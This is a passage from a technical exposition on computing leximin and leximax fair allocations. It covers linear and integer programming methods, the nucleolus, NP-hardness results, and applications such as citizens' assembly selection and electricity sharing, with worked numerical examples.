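\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{i \in S} L_i(p) \le \eta_r \quad \text{for every set } S \text{ of } r \text{ groups},\ r = 1, \dots, k, \\
& \sum_j p_j = 1, \quad p_j \ge 0 \text{ for every } j.
\end{aligned}
$$

The values $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_{k-1}$ are constants from the earlier stages, and $\eta_k$ is a variable. The smallest achievable $k$th-largest loss is $\gamma_k = \eta_k - \eta_{k-1}$.

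There are only $n$ programmes, but the later ones have many constraints. Stage $k$ has one for every set of up to $k$ groups, so the last stage has $2^n - 1$, which is 1,048,575 for 20 groups and more than a billion for 30.

We can check all of these constraints without listing them by sorting the groups' losses. Given proposed probabilities and a proposed $\eta_k$, we compute the losses, sort them from largest to smallest, and compare the running totals with $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_k$. If the $r$ largest losses add up to more than $\eta_r$, the constraint for those $r$ groups is violated. If no running total is too large, every constraint holds, because no other set of $r$ groups has a larger sum.

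A procedure like this, which confirms that all the constraints hold or returns a violated one, is called a *separation oracle*. The *ellipsoid method* can solve a linear programme using only a separation oracle. It encloses the solutions in an ellipsoid and uses each violated constraint to shrink the ellipsoid. Henzinger and colleagues combine the two to choose a committee at random, with each candidate's probability of selection as a variable. They prove that their algorithm runs in time polynomial in the numbers of groups and candidates, even though the number of constraints is exponential. The ellipsoid method is slow in practice, so a common alternative is to solve the programme with a few constraints, sort the resulting losses, add any constraint they violate and solve again. Diana and colleagues' learning algorithm relies on the same sorting step.

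Ogryczak and colleagues avoid the long list altogether. Using linear programming duality, they derive a formula for the sum of the $k$ smallest utilities, which for losses becomes

$$s_k(x) = \min_t \Big\{ k t + \sum_{i=1}^n \max(x_i - t,\, 0) \Big\}.$$

To check it, let $t$ be any number and $S$ any set of $k$ groups. The losses in $S$ add up to $kt + \sum_{i \in S} (x_i - t)$, which is at most the expression in braces, so that expression is never below $s_k(x)$. It equals $s_k(x)$ at $t = x_{(k)}$, because only losses above $t$ contribute to its second term. For losses of (0.40, 0.30, 0.10) and $k = 2$, setting $t = 0.30$ gives $0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70$, the sum of the two largest.

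For each $r$ from 1 to $k$, all the constraints on sets of $r$ groups can then give way to

$$r\,t_r + \sum_{i=1}^n d_{ri} \le \eta_r, \qquad d_{ri} \ge L_i(p) - t_r, \qquad d_{ri} \ge 0.$$

Each rank adds $n + 1$ variables, so the last stage has $n^2 + n$ extra variables. With 20 groups, 420 extra variables and 420 constraints replace the million or so constraints of the original programme. This count excludes the requirement that each $d_{ri}$ be non-negative. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* uses the same device for lotteries over options. The device also works without randomisation if every group's loss is convex in a model's parameters and the parameters range over a convex set. The parameters then replace the probabilities, and each stage becomes a convex programme.

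### Two models and three groups

Suppose model $h_1$ has losses (0.40, 0.30, 0.10) and model $h_2$ has losses (0.40, 0.10, 0.20). Putting weight $w$ on $h_1$ and $1 - w$ on $h_2$ gives

$$L_1 = 0.40, \qquad L_2 = 0.10 + 0.20w, \qquad L_3 = 0.20 - 0.10w.$$

Group 1's loss is 0.40 whatever the weight, and the other two groups' losses never exceed 0.30. Every mixture is therefore minimax-optimal, so Stage 1 gives $\eta_1 = 0.40$ and rules out none of them.

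Stage 2 has one constraint for each pair of groups:

$$0.50 + 0.20w \le \eta_2, \qquad 0.60 - 0.10w \le \eta_2, \qquad 0.30 + 0.10w \le \eta_2.$$

The first left-hand side rises with $w$ and the second falls, so the smallest possible $\eta_2$ is where they meet, at $w = 1/3$. There both equal 0.567, and the third is only 0.333.

At stage 3 the total loss is $0.70 + 0.10w$. Without the bounds from stage 2, it would be smallest at $w = 0$, but those bounds allow only $w = 1/3$, so $\eta_3 = 0.733$. The leximax-optimal losses are (0.40, 0.167, 0.167), and their running totals, 0.40, 0.567 and 0.733, equal the optimal values from the three stages.

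| Weight on $h_1$ | Losses | Largest | Sum of two largest | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (model $h_2$) | (0.40, 0.10, 0.20) | 0.40 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| 1/3 | (0.40, 0.167, 0.167) | 0.40 | 0.567 | 0.733 |
| 1/2 | (0.40, 0.20, 0.15) | 0.40 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| 1 (model $h_1$) | (0.40, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.40 | 0.700 | 0.800 |

Minimising the average loss selects $h_2$, and so does a common shortcut that optimises the worst outcome first and then the average. Ogryczak and colleagues call this shortcut the augmented max-min solution and describe it as a very rough approximation to the full rule. Moving from $h_2$ to the leximax optimum lowers group 3's loss by 0.033 and raises group 2's by 0.067. Since the computation is exact, anyone who finds that trade unreasonable is objecting to leximax itself.

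### Freezing groups whose loss cannot fall

On a convex set, a faster method works with named groups instead of ranks. It minimises the largest loss, finds the groups whose loss cannot fall further, fixes their losses at that level, and repeats with the remaining groups. In the example, the first round gives 0.40 and fixes group 1's loss. The second round minimises the larger of the other two losses, which gives 0.167 at $w = 1/3$ and fixes both. This method solves two programmes instead of three, and neither involves sums.

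Let $B$ be the set of frozen groups and $b_i$ the level at which group $i$ was frozen. Each round minimises $\tau$ subject to $L_i \le \tau$ for the unfrozen groups and $L_i \le b_i$ for the frozen ones. An unfrozen group is added to $B$ if its loss equals the minimum $\tau$ in every optimal solution.

Convexity guarantees that at least one unfrozen group is stuck at $\tau$. If each unfrozen group had a solution that put its loss below $\tau$, averaging these solutions would put every unfrozen group below $\tau$ at once, which contradicts the choice of $\tau$ as the minimum. Averaging also shows that all the groups that are not stuck can fall below $\tau$ together. The frozen groups therefore occupy the next ranks of the sorted loss vector, and the following round can start with the groups below them.

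One way to find the stuck groups is to take each unfrozen group with a loss of $\tau$ separately and minimise its loss while keeping all the bounds. The group is frozen if the minimum is still $\tau$. Ogryczak and colleagues count $n + 1$ programmes if every group freezes in the first round, but roughly $n^2/2$ in a bad case.

Their quicker version needs no tests. Solving a linear programme also produces a *multiplier* for each constraint, which measures how much the optimal value would change if the constraint were slightly relaxed. The multipliers $\lambda_i$ on the constraints $L_i \le \tau$ are non-negative and add up to 1. By duality, the weighted average $\sum_i \lambda_i L_i$ is at least $\tau$ for every option that respects the frozen levels. In any solution of the programme, none of the losses in this average exceeds $\tau$, so each group with a positive multiplier must have a loss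 of exactly $\tau$. It is therefore safe to freeze all of these groups immediately. In the second round of the example, the multipliers are 1/3 for group 2 and 2/3 for group 3, and

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.10 + 0.20w) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.20 - 0.10w) = 0.167$$

for every $w$, so no mixture can bring both losses below 0.167.

At least one multiplier is positive in each round, so $n$ programmes are enough. *Equitable Core Imputations for Max-Flow, MST and $b$-Matching Games* (2024) applies the same rule to linear programmes that arise in cooperative games. A group with a multiplier of zero may also be stuck, so the next round can return the same $\tau$. This requires solving an extra programme but does not affect the answer.

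| Method | Programmes | Size of the largest programme |
|---|---|---|
| Sums over all sets of groups | $n$ | $2^n - 1$ constraints |
| Sums in compact form | $n$ | $n^2 + n$ extra variables |
| Freezing, with a test for each group | up to roughly $n^2/2$ | $n$ constraints |
| Freezing, with multipliers | at most $n$ | $n$ constraints |

Freezing often takes far fewer rounds than there are groups. Ogryczak and colleagues divided the capacity of a 16-node network among its 120 pairs of nodes in 12 rounds, whereas the method based on sums would ordinarily have needed 120 stages. The first round froze 63 pairs at a flow of 5.286, and the last froze one pair at 82.145. The computation took 0.2 seconds on an ordinary PC of the time.

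Without convexity, there may be no group to freeze. If the only options have losses (0.40, 0.10) and (0.20, 0.40), the smallest achievable largest loss is 0.40. Each group has a loss below 0.40 under one of the options, so neither is stuck and the method halts, although the first option is the leximax optimum. Ogryczak and colleagues give a similar example with utilities, and *Efficient Approximation Methods for Lexicographic Max-Min Optimization* (2024) repeats the warning for discrete problems in general. If the options can be mixed, putting weight 0.4 on the first gives both groups a loss of 0.28, and both freeze. Freezing also depends on solving each programme exactly because, as Hartman and colleagues point out, a small error can make it look as if no group is stuck.

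### Filling shared links

When several connections share a network and each has a fixed route, freezing is simple enough to do by hand. Engineers call this version *progressive filling* or *water-filling*. The quantities are data rates, so larger is better and the rule is leximin. The method starts every connection's rate at zero and raises all the rates together until some link is full. It then freezes the connections that use that link and keeps raising the others, repeating this until every connection crosses a full link.

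Suppose six connections share three links.

| Link | Capacity | Connections | Unused after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 10 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 9 | 5, 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The next link to fill is the one with the least unused capacity per unfrozen connection. At the start these shares are 2 for P, 3.33 for Q and 4.5 for R. All rates rise to 2, P fills up, and connections 1, 2 and 3 freeze. Q then has 4 units left for two connections and R has 5 left for two, so connections 4, 5 and 6 rise by another 2 and Q fills up. Connection 6 takes the last unit on R. The final rates are (2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 5).

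Anyone can check an answer like this without repeating the computation, by confirming that each connection crosses at least one *bottleneck*, a full link on which no other connection has a higher rate. Raising a connection's rate then requires lowering the rate of another connection on its bottleneck, which was no higher to begin with. Here P is the bottleneck for connections 1, 2 and 3, Q for 4 and 5, and R for 6. R is full but is not a bottleneck for connection 5, because connection 6 has a higher rate.

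Filling works because every constraint is an upper limit on a sum of rates, so lowering a rate never breaks a constraint and all the connections can start at zero. A minimum rate for some connection, or a requirement that rates add up to a fixed total, could rule out that starting point. If traffic can be split among several routes, a connection that uses a full link is not necessarily stuck, because its traffic might go another way. The engineer then needs the linear programmes of the freezing method, as in the 16-node network.

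### The nucleolus as a leximax problem over coalitions

The *nucleolus*, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, is the leximax optimum when the loss vector lists every possible coalition's complaint about a division of joint earnings. A cooperative game has a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value $v(S)$ for each coalition $S$, which is what its members could earn on their own. The players divide $v(N)$ among themselves, with $x_i$ going to player $i$. A coalition's complaint, usually called its *excess*, is

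$$e(S, x) = v(S) - \sum_{i \in S} x_i.$$

A division is eligible only if it gives each player at least what they could earn alone. Without this condition, the solution is called the *pre-nucleolus*.

For each coalition the excess is a linear function of the payoffs, so freezing works with coalitions in place of groups. Suppose three players can earn 12 together. Players 1 and 2 could earn 10 without player 3, players 1 and 3 could earn 6, players 2 and 3 could earn 2, and nobody could earn anything alone. Because the payoffs add up to 12, the excesses are:

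| Coalition | Excess | At (7.5, 3.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| {3} | $-x_3$ | −1 |
| {1, 2} | $x_3 - 2$ | −1 |
| {1, 3} | $x_2 - 6$ | −2.5 |
| {2, 3} | $x_1 - 10$ | −2.5 |
| {2} | $-x_2$ | −3.5 |
| {1} | $-x_1$ | −7.5 |

The excesses of {3} and {1, 2} always add up to −2, so the larger is at least −1, and it equals −1 only if $x_3 = 1$. The first round therefore gives player 3 a payoff of 1 and freezes these two excesses. It settles nothing else, since every division from (9, 2, 1) to (6, 5, 1) has a largest excess of −1. In the second round, players 1 and 2 share the remaining 11, so the excesses of {1, 3} and {2, 3} add up to −5. The larger is smallest when both are −2.5, which gives the nucleolus, (7.5, 3.5, 1).

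The set of divisions that minimise the largest excess is called the *least core*, and researchers have begun to use it to explain machine learning models, with input features or training examples as the players. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) shows that the choice within the least core can change the explanation. In its example, four useful players contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two distractors contribute 5 each. A coalition earns a bonus of 60 only if it contains all four useful players and neither distractor, so all six players together are worth 50. The four useful players alone are worth 100 and the two distractors alone are worth 10, so in any division of the 50 the excesses of these two coalitions add up to 60, and the largest excess is at least 30.

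A linear programming solver returned a correct minimax division, which achieves 30, but it gave the fourth useful player 44 and one distractor +5. These credits are misleading because the solver stopped after the first rank. The pre-nucleolus, which allows negative credit, gives the useful players 13.5, 15.5, 19.5 and 21.5, each 7.5 above the player's contribution, and gives both distractors −10.

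### Why the nucleolus is hard to compute

Six players form 62 coalitions, not counting the empty one and the full set. Twenty form 1,048,574, and each additional player roughly doubles the number. Few programmes are needed, because payoffs with a fixed total have only $n - 1$ degrees of freedom and, with suitable freezing, each round removes at least one. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus* (Meinhardt, 2025) cites a textbook proof that $n - 1$ programmes are enough. But each programme is difficult to solve because it has exponentially many constraints.

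Sorting does not help here because there are exponentially many excesses. A separation oracle has to find the coalition with the largest excess without listing every coalition, and how hard that is depends on the game. If the input is a table of every coalition's value, the programmes are not much longer than the input. The difficult cases are games in which a short description, such as a map of a network, determines all the values.

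One such game divides the cost of the cheapest network that connects every player to a common source. Faigle and colleagues proved in 1998 that computing its nucleolus is NP-hard, so most computer scientists would expect that no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists. A general method for all games with short descriptions would have to handle this one too. Meinhardt lists several narrower classes that do have polynomial-time algorithms, including assignment games, matching games and standard tree games.

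*Flow Games with Public Arcs* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for computing the nucleolus in polynomial time. After the first stage, the oracle has to find the worst coalition among those whose total payoff is not yet determined. Each coalition can be written as a list of ones and zeros showing who belongs to it. If a coalition's list is a linear combination of the lists for the frozen coalitions and the full set, the earlier stages have already determined its total payoff. The oracle therefore looks for the worst coalition whose list is outside the linear subspace spanned by those lists. The nucleolus can be computed in polynomial time if this search and the first stage both take polynomial time and the first stage's constraints are not too complicated to write down.

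A game is *convex* if a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. In 2025, Maggiorano and colleagues announced an algorithm for convex games that avoids the ellipsoid method. It repeatedly reduces the game to one with fewer players, relying on the fact that the nucleolus of the original game remains a solution of the smaller one. Meinhardt objects that other solutions, including the core (the divisions under which no coalition has a positive excess), also have this property, so the algorithm may return a division that is not the nucleolus. Even if Meinhardt is right, a polynomial algorithm for convex games exists, because an earlier one based on the ellipsoid method covers them. But Meinhardt considers that method too numerically unstable to be of much practical use.

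## Choosing among indivisible options

A developer who must deploy exactly one model from a short list of finished ones can choose it without optimisation software, by sorting each model's loss vector and going through the list once, keeping the better model at each comparison. With 1,000 models and 20 groups, that means sorting and comparing 20,000 numbers.

The same procedure becomes impractical when each option is a combination of smaller choices. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose a committee of 10 from 100 candidates, and a computer that checked a million of them a second would need about 200 days. Linear programmes can search infinitely many mixtures only because any two mixtures can be averaged. Committees can't be averaged in this way, because each candidate is either chosen or not. Most research on such choices measures outcomes as utilities, so the rule is usually leximin.

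### Why combinations are hard

Henzinger and colleagues prove that finding a leximin-optimal committee is NP-hard by translating a known hard problem, *minimum hitting set*, into it. That problem is to find the smallest collection of elements that includes at least one from each of several given sets. The elements become candidates and the sets become groups, and each group gets a utility of 1 for every committee member who belongs to its set.

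Suppose the four groups' sets are {A, B}, {B, C}, {C, D} and {A, D}. A committee of A and B gives the third group 0, while a committee of A and C gives every group 1. A group gets 0 exactly when the committee contains nobody from its set. Finding the highest achievable minimum utility for each committee size, starting from one, would therefore solve the hitting set problem. The size of the smallest hitting set is the first size at which that minimum reaches 1.

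The proof uses only the first stage of leximin, so the max-min rule is just as hard. Allowing a small error doesn't help, because a method that was always within 0.5 of the right minimum could distinguish a minimum of 0 from a minimum of 1. Henzinger and colleagues also consider the number of groups that get more than the minimum. Guaranteeing much more than 63% of the largest possible number is NP-hard. Repeatedly adding the candidate who represents the most groups that still have no representative already achieves 63%.

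When goods must stay whole, even the first stage, maximising the smallest utility, is hard. Computer scientists call this the *Santa Claus problem*, after a 2006 paper by Nikhil Bansal and Maxim Sviridenko in which Santa tries to make the least happy child as happy as possible. If two children both value five presents at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, the best minimum is 15, because 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4. Deciding whether an arbitrary list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard, so the problem is hard even for two children with identical values. Maximising the children's total utility is easier if a child's presents are worth the sum of their separate values, because Santa can give each present to whoever values it most.

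In a smaller example, used below, person 1 values a car at 6 and a bicycle at 2, and person 2 values the car at 4 and the bicycle at 1.

| Allocation | Utilities |
|---|---|
| Person 1 gets both | (8, 0) |
| Person 1 gets the car, person 2 the bicycle | (6, 1) |
| Person 1 gets the bicycle, person 2 the car | (2, 4) |
| Person 2 gets both | (0, 5) |

Leximin selects (2, 4), and maximizing the sum selects (8, 0). This example has only four allocations to check, but with three people and 20 goods there are about 3.5 billion.

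Network routing becomes similarly hard if each connection must send all its traffic along one path. Suppose three connections must each use one of two links, with capacities of 6 and 4. Putting two connections on the larger link gives rates of (3, 3, 4), and putting two on the smaller link gives (6, 2, 2), so the first is better under leximin. If the connections could split their traffic, each could have a rate of 3.33. Progressive filling is quick once the routes are fixed. But if each connection has two possible paths, every extra connection doubles the number of possible route assignments.

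Henzinger and colleagues report that finding the leximin routing is NP-complete in general, and that Jon Kleinberg, Yuval Rabani and Éva Tardos found a 2-approximation in 1999. Henzinger and colleagues describe this as a routing in which no connection can gain unless another that is more than twice as badly off loses. Read literally, that is stricter than leximin, because two connections that share a link equally are at the exact optimum, yet each can gain at the other's expense. They presumably mean a natural relaxation, in which any gain must reduce the rate of another connection whose rate is at most twice the gainer's.

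### Exact search, one stage at a time

The sequential method doesn't need convexity if each stage is solved exactly. The $k$th-largest loss is at most $\tau$ if and only if no more than $k-1$ groups have losses above $\tau$, which software can check by counting.

*Integer programming* extends linear programming to variables that must be whole numbers. Let $x$ describe the choice, with a 1 for each candidate or good selected and a 0 for each one left out, and let $L_i(x)$ be group $i$'s loss. Stage $k$ minimises $\tau_k$ subject to

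$$L_i(x) \le \tau_r + M z_{ri}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^n z_{ri} \le r - 1, \qquad z_{ri} \in \{0, 1\}$$

for every group $i$ and every $r$ from 1 to $k$. The levels $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_{k-1}$ are constants from earlier stages. Setting $z_{ri} = 1$ exempts group $i$ from level $\tau_r$, provided that $M$ is at least as large as any possible loss, and the second condition allows only $r-1$ exemptions.

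For the options (0.40, 0.10) and (0.20, 0.40), on which the freezing method halts, the first stage sets $\tau_1$ to 0.40 and keeps both. The second stage exempts one group, leaving 0.10 under the first option and 0.20 under the second, so it selects the first. The programmes based on running sums also work with whole-number choices.

Integer programming software usually first lets choices be fractional, which gives a bound on how good a whole-number solution could be. It then tries the possible values of one fractional choice at a time and discards any branch whose bound is worse than a solution it has already found.

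*Constraint programming* describes the problem as variables with finite lists of possible values and rules about which combinations are allowed. The solver assigns values one by one and removes values that the rules now exclude. Sylvain Bouveret and Michel Lemaître adapted this approach to leximin in *Computing leximin-optimal solutions in constraint networks* (2009). One of their methods states the counting condition directly, as a rule that at least $n-k+1$ people must have a utility of at least a given level, and raises that level as far as possible. This suits problems whose rules are awkward to write as linear inequalities.

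Both approaches return an exact optimum if every search finishes, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Hartman and colleagues list combinatorial auctions and assigning papers to referees among the problems where leximin is NP-hard. They observe that studies of such problems typically offer either heuristics or exact but slow algorithms, and test them on small instances.

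### Leximin lotteries from weighted sums

Someone willing to choose by lottery can often avoid this difficulty. A leximin lottery is one whose expected utilities are leximin-optimal. The linear programmes for mixtures could find one, but they need a variable for every option, and there may be trillions. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* avoids this problem with a method that only has to maximise weighted sums of utilities.

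Each stage asks whether some lottery can bring the expected utilities up to a given level, and raises or lowers the level according to the answer. The dual of the linear programme behind this question has a weight $c_i$ for each person, a few other variables, and one constraint for each option $s$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\, u_i(s) \le 1.$$

Finding the option with the largest weighted sum is enough to check all these constraints at once, because if that option satisfies its constraint, so does every other. The ellipsoid method requires only this check, so any algorithm that maximises weighted sums can serve as its separation oracle.

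In the example with the car and the bicycle, the right weights are 0.4 for person 1 and 0.6 for person 2. The four weighted sums, in the order of the table, are 3.2, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.0. None exceeds 3.2, so no lottery can give both people an expected utility above 3.2. A lottery that gives person 1 the bicycle and person 2 the car with probability 0.8, and gives person 1 both items with probability 0.2, gives each person an expected utility of 3.2. The best allocation without a lottery gives person 1 a utility of 2.

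The utilities must be non-negative, and the solver must accept any non-negative weights. A solver that relies on everyone's utilities adding up to the same total may fail once the weights rescale them. If the solver is exact, the lottery is exactly leximin-optimal, and the computation takes polynomial time, not counting the time spent in the solver. If the solver only guarantees a fraction $\alpha$ of the best weighted sum, the lottery is approximately leximin-optimal with the same factor $\alpha$. The lottery gives positive probability to only a polynomial number of options, so it is short enough to write down.

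When each person's value for a bundle is the sum of its goods' values, the solver can give each good to the person with the highest weighted value for it. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* therefore finds an exact leximin lottery in polynomial time, even though the Santa Claus problem is NP-hard for the same goods. If extra goods add less and less value (*submodular* utilities), the paper's method guarantees a factor of 0.5, or about 0.63 with high probability, and achieving a better factor than 0.63 is NP-hard. For lotteries over which groups can attend an event with limited room, or which public projects fit a budget, the weighted problem is a version of the *knapsack problem* of packing the most valuable items into a limited space. Fast approximations can come as close to the optimum as desired.

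Whether a similar reduction works directly for losses is an open question. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a developer can use one minus the loss as a utility, but an approximation factor then gives a much weaker guarantee about the loss. For example, a factor of 0.9 allows a utility of 0.98 to fall to 0.882, which raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.118.

### Citizens' assemblies

The best-documented use of a leximin lottery is the selection of citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who deliberate on a policy question. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, then draw the panel from those who accept. Some groups, such as graduates, accept more often than others, so the organisers set quotas. For example, a panel of 40 might have to include between 19 and 21 women. Organisers usually can't give every volunteer the same chance, because members of groups that are scarce in the pool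 need higher chances for the panel to meet its quotas.

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, treat each volunteer's probability of selection as a utility and choose the leximin-optimal lottery over panels that meet the quotas. Finding even one such panel is hard in theory. Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, starts with a few panels and computes the best lottery over them. It then uses an integer programme to find the panel that would most improve the lottery, and repeats both steps until no new panel helps. Like the reduction above, this method, called *column generation*, avoids listing every option.

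The researchers compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, the method the UK's Sortition Foundation previously used, on data from ten real panels. Five of these panels appear below. The figures for LEGACY are upper limits estimated from 10,000 simulated panels.

| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Equal chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN | Time for LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 20.0% | 1 second |
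| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | 0.09% | 5.1% | 37 seconds |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% | 32.5% | 1 minute |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% | 2.4% | 7 minutes |
| Sortition Foundation (largest) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% | 2.6% | 67 minutes |

LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected in nine of the ten cases. In the median case, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels.

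The lowest chances in the table would be the same under the plain max-min rule, so they don't measure what the later comparisons add. Flanigan and colleagues also report that LEXIMIN lowered the Gini coefficient of the selection probabilities, a standard measure of inequality, by 5 to 16 percentage points relative to LEGACY in every case except MASS LBP. The Gini coefficient takes all the probabilities into account, but without a max-min baseline this result doesn't isolate the effect of the later comparisons either.

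### Classrooms and electricity

According to Shah's lecture slides, California's Proposition 39 requires school districts to share unused classrooms fairly with charter schools. Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah worked on this problem with a large Californian district in *Leximin Allocations in the Real World*. Each charter school names the sites it would accept and the number of classrooms it needs, and each site has a limited number to spare. A school can move only if one acceptable site has room for all its students, so its utility is the probability of getting all the classrooms it needs at one such site.

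The leximin lottery is *group strategyproof* here, meaning that no set of schools can all benefit by misreporting their needs. The expected number of classrooms in use is also at least a quarter of the maximum possible. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a district that wants to fill as many rooms as possible may find it weak.

Electricity has the advantage that households can take turns receiving it. *Fairly Wired* considers a power station that can't supply every household at once and measures each household's utility by the share of time it is connected. A connected household receives its full demand, and power reaches a household only if every household before it on the line is also connected.

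In the paper's example, three households each need 2 kilowatts and the station supplies 4. Household 2 lies beyond household 1 on one line, and household 3 has its own line. Connecting households 1 and 2 half the time and household 3 alone the other half gives each a utility of 0.5, which is the max-min value. The station has 2 kilowatts to spare while only household 3 is connected, so leximin also connects household 1 during that time, for utilities of (1, 0.5, 0.5).

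Even if every household has its own line, it is NP-hard to decide whether all of them can be connected at least half the time. If the supply is exactly half the total demand, this requires every connected set to use the whole supply, so the households must split into two sets with equal demand, which is the same partition problem as with the presents. *Fairly Wired* addresses this difficulty with the reduction to weighted sums, treating the lottery's probabilities as shares of time. If the network is a tree, with no loops, the weighted problem is a knapsack problem in which each chosen household must connect to the station through other chosen households. The resulting algorithm comes as close to the leximin optimum as desired in polynomial time. The paper has no experiments.

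Baghel, Ravsky and Segal-Halevi ran experiments with a related method in *k-times bin packing and its application to fair electricity distribution* (2023). They group households into "bins" whose total demand fits within the supply, put each household in $k$ different bins, and connect every bin for the same amount of time. If three households each need 1 kilowatt and the station supplies 2, ordinary packing needs two bins and connects each household only half the time. Packing each household twice takes three bins, one for each pair, and connects everyone two-thirds of the time. *Time and Supply Fairness in Electricity Distribution using k-times bin packing* (2026) proves that some finite $k$, depending only on the number of households, always gives the best result. On data from 367 Nigerian households, simple packing rules shared connection time more equally than earlier methods and ran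 in nearly linear time. The goal was to maximise the shortest connection time, so these tests are evidence about max-min rather than leximin.

### What a leximin allocation implies about envy

Leximin compares how much different people value their own bundles. It doesn't take into account whether anyone values somebody else's bundle more than their own, so a leximin-optimal allocation can leave a great deal of envy.

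When goods can't be divided, some envy is often unavoidable, as when two people want one car. The most studied substitute for envy-freeness is *envy-freeness up to any good*, or EFX. An allocation is EFX if each person values their own bundle at least as much as anyone else's bundle with one good removed, whichever good that is. It is $\alpha$-EFX if each person values their own bundle at least $\alpha$ times as much as the other bundle after any such removal.

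In *When Maximum Nash Welfare Becomes Strongly Fair*, Lin, Wu and Zhou (2025) study goods that each person values at either 1 or $k$, where $k$ is a whole number above 1. They prove that every leximin allocation is $1/k$-EFX and that no better guarantee is possible. Suppose $k = 10$ and there are 55 goods, each worth 1 to the first person and 10 to the second. Leximin gives the first person 50 goods and the second person 5, so both have a utility of 50. The second person values the first person's bundle at 490 even after one good is removed, nearly ten times the value of their own.

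To see why it can't get worse than $1/k$, let $t$ be the lowest utility. Nobody can have $t + 2$ or more goods, because moving one of them to the worst-off person would leave both people with at least $t + 1$. So removing one good from any bundle leaves at most $t$ goods, worth at most $kt$ to anyone.

The example depends on the units. Dividing each person's values by their total first would make both people value every good at 1/55, and leximin would then split the goods 28 to 27. Maximising the product of utilities (*maximum Nash welfare*) gives the same split without rescaling. Lin and colleagues cite a proof that this rule always satisfies EFX for goods with two possible values. But they show that with three possible values, it has no constant EFX guarantee either.

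When everyone must receive the same number of goods, as with shifts or teams, removing a good from one bundle makes the sizes unequal. In *Fairness Under Equal-Sized Bundles*, Mancho, Markakis and Protopapas (2025) instead ask whether some swap, or every swap, of a good for a better one from the other bundle would end the envy. In their example, three people rank nine goods in the same order, and the only leximin-optimal utilities are (50, 34, 31). The third person values their own bundle at 31 and the second person's at 34. One swap changes these values to 32 and 33, so the envy remains.

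Another allocation, with utilities of (50, 31, 32), passes the test. Its lowest utility is 31, the same as in the allocation leximin chooses, so max-min would allow either. Leximin rejects it because its second-lowest utility is 32 rather than 34, so the comparisons after the lowest utility cause the failure in this case. Mancho and colleagues note that leximin does pass the test if there are only two people or if everyone has the same values.

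Unlike the allocations in these examples, the classroom lottery is envy-free, because each school either gets what it needs or gets nothing, and the schools compare chances. Suppose one school would have a better chance with another's assignments than with its own. Then in some outcomes the other school gets rooms that would suit the first, while the first gets nothing. Giving the first school those rooms slightly more often would raise its chance and lower that of a school with a higher chance. This would be an improvement under leximin, so no such pair can exist at a leximin optimum.

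### What remains unfair after the draw

An envy-free lottery still leaves one school with classrooms and another without. In the example with the car and the bicycle, both people have an expected utility of 3.2, but person 2 has a 20% chance of getting nothing. The leximin choice without a lottery would have guaranteed person 2 the car.

Philosophers disagree about whether this matters. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* contrasts *ex ante* views, on which an allocation's fairness depends on people's chances before the draw, with *ex post* views, on which it depends on the results. It also suggests that people with stronger claims may object to an equal chance because it fails to respect the difference in claims. Leximin over probabilities ignores the strength of people's claims unless the utilities already include it.

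Tossing a coin between two tied options avoids favouring one side, but a group may care more about having a representative than about having had a chance of one. With the four groups above and a committee of one, picking each candidate with probability 1/4 gives every group a 1/2 chance of being represented, but two groups always end up without a representative.

Larger committees reduce the risk if the draw is designed well. Henzinger and colleagues include each candidate independently, with a probability chosen by the leximin computation. With $n$ candidates, each worth between 0 and 1 to a group, the chance that the group's utility falls more than $\delta$ below its expected value is less than $e^{-2\delta^2/n}$. For a committee of about 50 from 100 candidates and an expected utility of 25, the group gets at least half of that more than 95% of the time. Under an arbitrary lottery with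 the same expected utility, the group might get that much only a third of the time. A further rounding step fixes the committee's size at exactly 50 and keeps the guarantee. For a committee of 5 from the same 100 candidates and an expected utility of 2.5, the formula only shows that the chance of falling below half is less than 97%.

Repeating the draw also helps. If a developer has two models, whose losses for two groups are (0.30, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.30), it could toss a coin once and deploy the winner. One group would then have a loss of 0.30 for as long as the model was in use. Tossing the coin for every case would bring both groups' average losses close to 0.20. However, two people with identical records could then get different decisions, and the developer would have to explain to one of them that the difference came from a coin toss.

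## Tolerances, noise and unstable optima

The sequential method finds a leximax optimum if every stage is solved exactly. In practice, solvers stop within some tolerance, and losses measured on a sample differ from the true ones. Small errors of this kind hardly matter under the minimax criterion, because they change the optimal largest loss by a similarly small amount, but under leximax they can greatly change the losses at lower ranks.

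### How slack at the top reaches the third rank

Diana and colleagues give an example with two models that a developer may mix at random. Model $h_1$ has losses (0.5, 0.5, 0), and $h_2$ has losses $(0.5 + 2a,\ 0,\ 0.5)$ for some small positive $a$. Putting weight $w$ on $h_2$ gives

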